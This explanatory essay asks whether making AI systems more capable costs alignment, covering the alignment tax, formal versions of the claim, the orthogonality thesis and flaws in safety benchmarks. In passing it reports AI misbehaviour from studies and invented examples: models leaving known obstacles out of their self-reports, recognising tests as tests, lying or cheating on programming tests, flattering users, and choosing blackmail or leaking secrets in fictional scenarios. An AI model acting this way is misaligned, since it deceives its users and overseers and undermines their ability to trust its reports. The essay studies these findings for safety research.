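# Do capability gains cost alignment? How to test universal claims for and against a trade-off

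## The claim and the debate it comes from

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether making an AI system more capable also makes it less aligned, that is, less inclined to do what its developers and users intend. They also disagree about whether developers have to give up some capability to get an aligned system. Some people answer both questions with an unqualified no, and others with an unqualified yes. Either answer covers systems that nobody has built yet, so it is hard to judge from existing models alone.

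Suppose a developer announces that its next model will be more capable than the current one and no less aligned, and that the same will hold for every model it builds afterwards. The claim about the next model is an ordinary forecast, which the developer can check by building the model, testing it and comparing the results with its predecessor's. The claim about all later models is much stronger, because some of them may come from training methods that do not exist yet. A string of good test results would help, but the developer would also need a reason to expect the string to continue.

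Even the ordinary forecast can be difficult to check. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card (the developer's published report of test results) for two new OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reported that both models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests as tests. Whether that amounts to "no less aligned" depends on how much weight one gives to the exception. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he interprets even similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

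### Capability, alignment and training

Capability is how well a system performs tasks when it is trying to. Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. If an AI travel assistant misreads a timetable and books a flight from the wrong airport, that is a failure of capability, and it could be fixed by making the assistant better at reading timetables. If the assistant finds the right flight but books a more expensive one to collect a commission and hides the price difference, it is misaligned, and that skill would not help.

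This definition is narrower than some others. It leaves out which goals are worth having, and it allows an aligned system to make mistakes, even serious ones. It is also imprecise. Nobody can reliably read a model's intentions directly, so "trying" is partly shorthand for patterns in what the model does. The word hardly applies to systems too weak to make sense of their instructions.

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and acquires a lot of knowledge and skill. A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterward, including most of the work of making it helpful and well behaved.

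The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's own answers and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences. Finally, the developer trains the original model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, using the reward model to score its answers.

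Post-training can change both capability and alignment. RLHF makes a model easier to use as well as better behaved, and developers now also use reinforcement learning on a large scale to make models better at tasks such as programming. Comparing a model before and after post-training would show how much capability is lost to alignment only if pretraining supplied all the capability and post-training all the alignment.

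### Two directions of the question

People who ask whether alignment and capability conflict may have either of two comparisons in mind. The first is between aligned and unaligned versions of the same model, to see whether aligning it makes it perform worse. The second is between a developer's successive models, to see how added capability affects alignment. The two comparisons can give different answers, as an invented example shows.

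Two developers, Alder and Birch, each build two models. They give each model 100 tasks before and after alignment training. They then put each finished model in 100 situations where it could depart from its instructions. Unlike anyone in reality, they can tell for certain whether it tried to do as intended.

| Model | Tasks solved before alignment training | Tasks solved after | Situations in which the finished model tried to do as intended |
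|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 70 | 70 | 98 |
| Alder 2 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Birch 1 | 70 | 63 | 90 |
| Birch 2 | 85 | 76 | 96 |

Alignment training doesn't reduce the performance of Alder's models in either generation, but the more capable model is less aligned. Perhaps long training on automatically scored tasks taught it to aim for high scores, and the old alignment training is no longer enough to correct this. At Birch, alignment training reduces performance by about a tenth in each generation, yet the models become better aligned as they become more capable.

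So a developer in Alder's position could truthfully report that aligning its model did not reduce the model's capability, and still be wrong to promise that its next model will be no less aligned. If Birch switched to a better alignment method between its two models, the method may have caused the improvement in alignment, and the added capability may have contributed nothing or even worked against it. Anyone who compares successive real models has the same problem, since developers rarely change one thing at a time.

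### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is the usual name for the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a system aligned, compared with an unaligned alternative. It is also called a "safety tax" in some papers.

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave at a conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had already published part of the idea in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), where he argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it requires extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. Christiano's notion covered more than delay. He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having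 one that is competent, and he used "alignment tax" for what is lost by insisting on the former.

At one extreme, the tax is zero. The aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and requires no extra money or computing power, so a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning the system makes it useless, or nobody knows how to build an aligned version at all. People must then either deploy an unaligned system or go without the benefits of AI, according to *Alignment tax*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. Some writers call this tax maximal and others call it infinite, depending on the unit. A system cannot lose more than 100% of its performance, but if no amount of extra money or computing power would restore that performance, the tax measured in those units is infinite. According to the wiki entry, the likely outcome is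 somewhere between the extremes.

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the turn of 2023. One is the performance tax, a drop in what the model can do relative to an unaligned baseline. Leike defines it separately for each capability, so a model can have a tax on translation and none on arithmetic. The tax is negative when alignment training raises a score.

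Leike suggests converting the performance tax into computing power. If the aligned model falls short on a task but catches up by producing two answers and keeping the better one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on only a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. That figure counts all four answers as extra, but the model would have produced one of them anyway, so the added computation is 30%. A buyer can translate this measure into money, but it doesn't work when no number of extra attempts would close the gap.

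Development taxes are the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who supply feedback. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. Leike offered a rough guess that developing it cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model. The tax could therefore shrink as a share of the total if a developer spends far more on each new model, provided that the same alignment work is still enough.

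The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike recalled that it took about nine months for GPT-3, and he estimated that when he was writing, OpenAI could produce a fairly good result within three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect this speedup to last. He argued that the same techniques will eventually fail to align more capable models, particularly once the models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers will then need new methods and infrastructure.

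A developer can sometimes exchange one kind of tax for another. InstructGPT at first did worse than its baseline on some standard tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training. This reduced the performance tax but required some additional work. Someone who claims that alignment has no tax therefore has to specify whether they mean only that performance doesn't suffer, or also that alignment takes no extra money or time.

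### Positions in the debate

One view, which Steven Byrnes took in a 2021 post, is that a trade-off is unavoidable. The post's title describes "dials" between safety and capability as inevitable in advanced AI, and the LessWrong wiki lists it in its *alignment tax* entry. The opposite view is that developers can always avoid the trade-off if they find the right methods. Research that aims to shrink the tax, such as Christiano's, supports this view. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, also supports it by disputing the assumption that the tax can't be lower than zero.

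Other people think that capability and alignment improve together. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to match the higher stakes of more capable systems. Kornai and colleagues make a stronger claim in a 2023 paper quoted by Wiktionary. They promise a "safety dividend", in which more rational systems are both more capable and safer.

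Others think the answer varies from case to case, and Leike's later observations fit this view best. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after he moved to the AI company Anthropic, he recalls that several early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning lied or cheated on programming tests, while later and more capable models scored as considerably more aligned. He warns, however, that many current methods will not work the same way once people can no longer read and understand what models produce, as they still can today.

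### Why the answer matters

If a safety measure reduces a model's performance, competing companies may be tempted to skip it. Suppose two companies start from equally capable pretrained models and only one accepts a performance tax. Customers who care about performance then have a reason to choose the other. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, particularly for models that customers reach through a programming interface, where switching suppliers is easy. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is weak evidence on its own.

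This can also link the two directions of the question. Suppose alignment training keeps working on more capable models but reduces their performance by a growing share. Every new model could in principle be as aligned as the last. But a developer under commercial pressure might do less of the training each time, and its models would then become less aligned as they became more capable, even though capability itself didn't force this.

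Competition can also encourage alignment. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, a commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This argument has some merit, since customers want models that do what they ask, and Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. But customers can reward only what they notice, and most cannot tell whether a model that follows instructions well in ordinary use would also behave well in some rare and dangerous situation.

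*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a simple model in which a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that add the most safety within that limit. In this model, measures that reduce usefulness less let the developer gain more safety for the same total sacrifice. Redwood Research cautions that developers do not necessarily choose measures this way, so a developer may not adopt a measure even if it would reduce usefulness only slightly.

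A high tax is also more tolerable in some uses than in others. Leike's main example is using AI systems to do alignment research, where the system does not have to win customers. Suppose that, without a tax, the computing for that research would cost 1% of the next model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would add another 10% of the budget, for a total of 11%, which a developer might well accept. Leike adds that the performance tax on the next generation of models must not be much higher than on the current one, or the tax will compound from each generation to the next.

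## Stating exactly what is claimed

The sentence "more capable AI systems need not be less aligned" can mean that added capability never harms alignment, or only that developers can always avoid the harm by choosing the right methods. A single model whose alignment was harmed by added capability refutes the first claim but not the second, because other methods might have avoided the harm. So it helps to write the claim out in full before looking at any evidence.

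### Five versions of the claim

A capability increase is a rise from one level to a higher one, such as from solving 70 of 100 tasks to solving 85. A developer can usually produce the same increase in many ways, using different data, training methods and alignment training. A route is one complete way of producing an increase. Below, *i* stands for an increase, *r* for a route to it, and OK(*i*, *r*) for "reaching *i* by route *r* leaves alignment no worse". The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ¬ means "not".

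| Version | In notation | Negation | What one observation can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never costs: every capability increase leaves alignment no worse | ∀*i* ∀*r* OK(*i*, *r*) | ∃*i* ∃*r* ¬OK(*i*, *r*): some increase makes alignment worse | One increase with a loss refutes it. Nothing single proves it. |
| Never has to cost: every increase has some route that leaves alignment no worse | ∀*i* ∃*r* OK(*i*, *r*) | ∃*i* ∀*r* ¬OK(*i*, *r*): for some increase, every route makes alignment worse | No single test result proves or refutes it. |
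| Usually doesn't cost: most increases leave alignment no worse | OK(*i*, *r*) in more than half of cases | OK(*i*, *r*) in half of cases or fewer | Nothing single. It takes a sample. |
| Sometimes costs: some increase makes alignment worse | ∃*i* ∃*r* ¬OK(*i*, *r*) | ∀*i* ∀*r* OK(*i*, *r*): the same as "never costs" | One increase with a loss proves it. Nothing single refutes it. |
| Always costs: every increase makes alignment worse | ∀*i* ∀*r* ¬OK(*i*, *r*) | ∃*i* ∃*r* OK(*i*, *r*): some increase leaves alignment no worse | One increase without a loss refutes it. Nothing single proves it. |

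Either capability gains never reduce alignment or they sometimes do. If some gains reduce alignment and others don't, then "never" and "always" are both false. A critic who finds one model that is more capable and less aligned than its predecessor has therefore proved that gains sometimes reduce alignment, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable. A developer who builds one model that is more capable and just as aligned has refuted the claim that gains always reduce alignment, but may still find that the next model is less aligned.

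The no-trade-off claim can mean either that capability gains never reduce alignment or that they never have to reduce it. The unavoidable-trade-off claim is that they always reduce it. A pessimist can also make the milder claim that alignment methods will work up to some level of capability and that no method will work beyond it. This negates the claim that gains never have to reduce alignment, but it is compatible with a long series of harmless gains before that level. Barak's observation that models have so far become more aligned as they became more capable is mainly evidence that gains usually don't reduce alignment.

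The same five versions exist for the alignment tax. Here *i* is an improvement in alignment, *r* is a method of achieving it, and OK(*i*, *r*) means that the method does not reduce capability.

### Why one bad model does not refute "never has to cost"

Suppose a developer trains a model that solves 85 tasks instead of 70 and finds that it is clearly less aligned than the old one. This disproves the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment. It doesn't disprove the weaker claim that they never have to, because the developer tried only one training method, and another might have reached 85 without the loss. Ten more failures would make such a method seem less likely to exist, but they wouldn't rule it out. A well-aligned model that solves 85 tasks would show that 85 can be reached without the loss, but it wouldn't prove the weaker claim, because reaching 95 might still require one.

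The philosopher John Watkins called statements of this form "all-and-some". One example is "for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it." Gold resists nitric acid and hydrochloric acid separately, but a mixture of the two dissolves it, so a chemist who stopped after testing each acid alone would have wrongly concluded that no acid dissolves gold. Watkins argued that observation can neither prove nor refute such a statement when it covers an unlimited number of cases.

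*Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) shows that there are exceptions to the rule that such statements can't be falsified. Its main example is the economic claim that for every consumer, there is a mathematical function that ranks goods in the order of that consumer's preferences. Imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee, likes coffee at least as much as cocoa, and likes cocoa at least as much as tea. Any function that matched these preferences would have to give tea a higher number than itself. The consumer's choices therefore rule out every function at once, so nobody has to check them one by one. To refute "never has to cost", a critic needs something comparable, such as a proof that every route to some level of capability harms alignment, including untried routes.

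### Domain, baseline, tolerance and deadline

Each version also leaves details unspecified. The first is the domain, meaning the systems and routes that the claim covers. It could include every logically possible system, every system that people could feasibly build, or only the systems that developers will build.

The claim that capability gains never reduce alignment is false if it covers all feasible systems, because a developer could train a model on harder programming problems while rewarding it for sabotage. The claim that they always reduce alignment is also false, because a system that already sabotages everything has no alignment left to lose. These examples don't settle the disagreement about real AI development, which concerns capability gains that developers pursue while also trying to keep their systems aligned. A useful version of either claim has to be limited to those gains.

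Anyone claiming "never has to cost" has to specify the range of increases and the range of routes separately, because covering more increases makes the claim harder to satisfy, while allowing more routes makes it easier. If an optimist counts every conceivable training method as a route, the claim is easy to defend but of little use to a developer, who can't use a method that nobody has discovered.

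The baseline is the system the new one is compared with. Using the previous model as the baseline can hide a slow decline. If each of ten successive models is one percentage point less aligned than the one before, and losses of one point don't count, then every model passes even though the tenth is ten points below the starting level. Comparing all of them with one fixed model avoids this.

Another possible baseline is an equally capable unaligned system, which turns the question into one about the size of the alignment tax. The answer depends on which unaligned system one picks. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* compares InstructGPT with the pretrained GPT-3. On average, people preferred the answers of even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. By that measure the performance tax was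 strongly negative. But the pretrained GPT-3 was a weak baseline, since nobody had trained it to be helpful. A model trained only for usefulness, with no content restrictions, would have been a stronger one, and Leike acknowledges that the human judgements don't measure any performance lost to such restrictions.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest loss we are willing to ignore. Suppose a model does as intended 90% of the time, and a developer tests it twice, each time in 100 randomly chosen situations. The second score will be lower than the first nearly half the time, although the model hasn't changed. With no tolerance, chance alone would soon make "never costs" look false. OK(*i*, *r*) therefore means that the new system's alignment score is no more than ε below the baseline. "Always costs" needs a tolerance too, because otherwise its defenders can answer every good result by saying that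 the loss was too small to measure.

The right tolerance depends on the kind of failure and on the use. A one-point loss from slightly exaggerated progress reports is less serious than a one-point loss from sabotage. For the performance tax, the tolerance can be much larger in alignment research than in a competitive market, as Leike argued. People should choose the tolerance before they see the results, because afterward they can easily find one that gives the verdict they wanted.

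Finally, the result depends on how much time is allowed for repair. OpenAI recovered most, but not all, of InstructGPT's losses on standard tests. The first attempt therefore shows a larger loss than the repaired model, which shows no loss at all if the tolerance is generous enough. Without a deadline, a defender of "never has to cost" can respond to any bad model by promising a future repair.

A deadline solves this problem. According to Mongin, Watkins's argument was mainly about all-and-some statements that have no limits of place, time or number. Anyone can check whether the next room contains a solvent for a particular metal. Similarly, the claim that developers will always repair a loss of alignment within six months can be refuted by a single model whose loss is still unrepaired after that time. This claim differs slightly from the original, because developers might fail to find a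 good route in time even if one exists. For most practical decisions the claim with a deadline is more useful, although six months is too long if a misaligned system could do serious damage in its first week.

A precise version of the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment might be that every model a certain developer releases before 2030, if it solves more tasks than its predecessor, will do as intended at release in at least 93% of test situations, two points below today's model. A single model that scores below 93% could refute this claim, and someone could prove it in 2030 by checking every model it covers.

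### An example of a misread claim: the orthogonality thesis

People on both sides of the trade-off debate can easily read too much into the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated it as the view that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

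In the notation above, this is a claim of the form "for every level and every goal, there is at least one possible agent". Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, states the thesis as "there exists at least one possible agent such that…" and adds that it needn't be true of every design. One exception is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can only pursue goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds. This exception doesn't refute the thesis, for the same reason that one bad model doesn't refute "never has to cost".

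Several theses have gone by this name. Arbital distinguishes the weak form, that such an agent is possible, from a strong form, that the agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or defective. Suppose aliens offered to pay people handsomely for every paperclip they made. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at making them as the people working for the money. The strong form would be false if, say, the agent had to be a little stupid not to notice that making paperclips is pointless.

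Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent. He also separates agents that can exist in theory, agents that could exist in our world, and agents that humans could build. For the last group he claims no proof and defends only the weaker view that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals. Müller and Cannon (2022), in an article on existential risk from AI, omit these qualifications and give the thesis as "Any level of intelligence can go along with any goal", which Armstrong's example refutes.

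Some critics of Bostrom's thesis have a much stronger claim in mind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes to the thesis's supporters an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper objects that evolved intelligence is never free of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may be a good objection to the idea that intelligence and values are unrelated in real minds. But Bostrom's thesis requires only that exceptions are possible, so it could be true even if nearly every intelligent system had the same values.

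The philosopher Peter Railton suggested that moral abilities and general intelligence may develop together. If so, a superintelligent system would probably have good goals. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also interprets the thesis modestly, as the claim that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

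The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* addresses a different question, whether a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. A system with separate parts for predicting the world, planning and scoring outcomes can do this, because someone can replace the scoring part without changing the rest. Many systems trained with reinforcement learning can't, because they learn directly which actions earn reward and may perform badly when the reward changes. Developers accept this because such systems take much less computing power to run. They could still build a separate system for each goal, which the post calls orthogonality in design.

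None of these theses settles whether real capability gains cost alignment. If Bostrom's thesis is true and covers the goal of doing what one's developers intend, then at more or less every level of capability, both an aligned system and a misaligned one are possible. Across all possible systems, "never costs" and "always costs" would both be false, and "never has to cost" would be roughly true. But possible systems include many that nobody will ever know how to build. Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build one.

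The other theses leave the question open too. Even if the strong form is true, an aligned system might perform worse than an unaligned one, because working out what people intend and keeping to it may be harder than making paperclips. Even if we can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its high intelligence alone, we may be able to infer a lot from how its developers trained it. Armstrong expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of goals with particular methods. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. How easily a running system can switch goals is also a different question from whether further training will change its goals when nobody wants it to.

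Dung's argument comes closest to the methods developers use. He claims that they can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward that isn't too rare. Some video-game agents, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use such varied rewards to train a system that handles many complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, high capability would limit which goals a system can have. Researchers can't answer that question with philosophical arguments about possible minds, so they have to study the systems that developers can train.

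### One set of results under every version

Suppose a developer releases four models, each more capable than the last. It tests each model in 1,000 situations at release, and again six months later after repairing any faults it found. The repairs don't affect how many tasks the models solve. As before, assume the developer can tell for certain whether a model tried to do as intended.

| Model | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Situations in which it tried to do as intended, at release | The same, six months later |
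|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 950 | 950 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 960 | 960 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 920 | 965 |
| Model 4 | 90 | 945 | 970 |

The next table gives the verdict on each version of the claim under five ways of counting these results. The claims also cover the developer's future models, so "open" means that the results neither prove nor refute the claim. For "usually doesn't cost", the table shows how many comparisons were favourable, because two or three cases are too few to settle that claim.

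| Comparison | Never costs | Never has to cost | Usually doesn't cost | Sometimes costs | Always costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model with its predecessor, at release | False | Open | 2 of 3 | True | False |
| Each model with its predecessor, at release, ignoring losses of up to 50 situations | Open | Open | 3 of 3 | Open | False |
| Each later model with Model 1, at release | False | Open | 1 of 3 | True | False |
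| Only models that solve at least 80 tasks, with Model 1, at release | False | Open | 0 of 2 | True | Open |
| Each model with its predecessor, six months after release | Open | Open | 3 of 3 | Open | False |

Most of the disagreement comes from Model 3. At release it did as intended in 40 fewer situations than Model 2, which refutes "never costs" unless the tolerance is at least that large or the developer gets time for repairs. Model 4 looks like an improvement compared with Model 3 but a slight decline compared with Model 1. "Always costs" is false in every row that includes Model 2 and survives only when limited to the two most capable models.

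The claim "never has to cost" remains undecided throughout. The repaired Model 3 shows that a model can go from 70 tasks to 80 without a loss, but there might be no way to reach 95 without one. If the claims covered only these four models, there would be no later results to wait for. "Never costs" would be true six months after release, and "always costs" would be true at release for the two most capable models, compared with Model 1.

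## Measuring capability and alignment separately

To test any of these claims on real models, a developer needs one score for capability and another for alignment. Nobody can directly observe what a model is trying to do, so the alignment score has to come from something easier to see, such as users' ratings or the model's behaviour in simulated situations. When a model becomes more skilful, some of these scores go up and others go down, even if the model tries just as hard as before to do what people intend. The choice of score can therefore determine, before anyone tests a model, whether capability gains will appear to cost alignment.

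### How a definition can settle the question

Suppose a developer measures alignment by asking users whether they approve of a model's answers. Users approve only when the model both tries to do what they asked and succeeds. The old model tries in 95 of 100 cases and succeeds in 60% of those, so it gets 57 approvals. The new model tries in 90 cases and succeeds in 80% of those, so it gets 72. The new model's alignment score is 15 points higher, even though it is less aligned.

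The approval rate is the share of cases in which the model tries, multiplied by its success rate when it does. It can rise even while the model tries less often, as long as the success rate rises fast enough. If the developer uses the approval rate to measure both capability and alignment, the two scores are the same number and have to rise together.

A definition of alignment can also guarantee a trade-off. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, because GPT-5 can produce harmful output that GPT-2 could not. That is a sensible way to judge how much harm a model could do. But if someone uses it to measure alignment, every gain in a dangerous skill counts as a loss of alignment, whatever the model's goals are.

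Some widely used tests have a similar problem. AgentHarm tests AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, on harmful tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) calculates a safety score from the results as one minus the average share of each task that the agent completed. An agent can therefore get the same score whether it refuses a task or tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It may have refused most of the harmful tasks or simply been bad at them.

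### Did GPT-4 have a negative alignment tax?

People who believe in negative alignment taxes often cite GPT-4. After post-training, it was both more useful and better behaved than its base model, which had only been through pretraining. They argue that if alignment reduced capability, the base model should have been more useful.

One objection is that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing in this comparison, because a model that ignores its instructions is neither. Another is that post-training taught GPT-4 both to answer requests and to decline some of them. Answering requests made it more useful to everyone, including criminals, while declining some made it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. The large gain in usefulness from the first change could easily hide a small loss from the second.

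The base model is also a weak baseline, as the pretrained GPT-3 was for InstructGPT. A stronger baseline is a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse anything, and developers do build such models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which Anthropic uses to test, for example, how well the model could run an online influence campaign if it didn't refuse. Comparing a helpful-only model with the finished one on ordinary work would come much closer to measuring the alignment tax.

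According to one critic of the GPT-4 example, a clear positive tax would mean that the base model sometimes wrote professional code with a deliberately hidden security flaw, while the finished model reliably wrote honest code at a beginner's level. GPT-4 showed no such pattern, which is some evidence against a large tax. Supporters of the example also argue that companies used RLHF because it made their models sell, and that another safety technique might spread for the same reason, even if the part that teaches refusal slightly reduces capability. The objections to the example don't refute this argument.

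### Is alignment itself a capability?

Some people think the distinction between alignment and capability is confused. A programmer who builds a chess program intends it to win, so on this view a program that wins more often is both more capable and more aligned. GPT-4 gives answers closer to what users want than GPT-3 does, and much of that improvement came from training it with more computing power.

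The usual reply is that the weaker chess program was also trying to win, so if alignment is about what a system tries to do, the two programs are equally aligned and differ only in skill. This reply works well for chess, where the goal is simple, but less well for an assistant that has to figure out what a vague request means. Understanding people's intentions is a skill, and a model without it can't reliably try to do the right thing.

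But understanding what people want is not enough for alignment, since a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and still act against them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests, notes that in several of them agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. More understanding would not obviously make these agents safer.

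Calling alignment a capability doesn't rule out a trade-off, because a model can get better at one thing and worse at another. On a test of factual knowledge, Claude Opus 5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it also gave more false ones and admitted ignorance less often. The question would then be whether one capability, doing what people intend, declines as the others improve.

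### "Safetywashing" and what came after it

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how far common safety benchmarks measured general capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The researchers worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's capability score was its value on that combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models.

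Next, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if there is no relationship. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

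| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
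| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, reports that around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The paper's alignment benchmarks were MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which both depend on which answers people prefer, so the problem of the approving users applies to them too. ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. Ren and colleagues suggested that this difference might explain the opposite results, but warned against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

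The choice of calibration measure also affected the result. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with the language models' accuracy. Another, which compares only confidence with accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A researcher using the same models and questions could have reported either that calibration improves with capability or that it hardly does.

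A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is measuring the wrong thing, since capable models may really be more truthful. A negative correlation is also hard to interpret, because the models came from different developers who trained them in different ways. The sycophancy result shows that the more capable chat models of 2024 tended to flatter users more, but not that their extra capability was the cause.

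Later studies suggest that safety benchmarks have problems beyond their overlap with capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and that tests of different properties should agree less. Safety benchmarks labelled as testing the same property often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A claim that bias fell as capability rose could therefore be based on a score that reflects reasoning more than bias.

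Wang and colleagues found that a trade-off can easily appear by chance when few models are tested. They compared models' scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. In the first seven models they tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

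R-Judge's main score has a defect of its own. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

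In this study, capability was also linked to better behaviour on some tests and worse behaviour on others. Models with more academic knowledge did better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such choices). Neither figure is precise, because each comparison included only about 20 models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It adds that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general capability gains would predict. None of this later work supports using a single number for both capability and safety.

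### Propensity and misalignment risk

A model can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. Propensity is how often a system tends to misbehave when it could. Misalignment risk is the expected harm from that misbehaviour, which also depends on how capable the system is and what it has access to. As a rough formula:

Risk = opportunities × propensity × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

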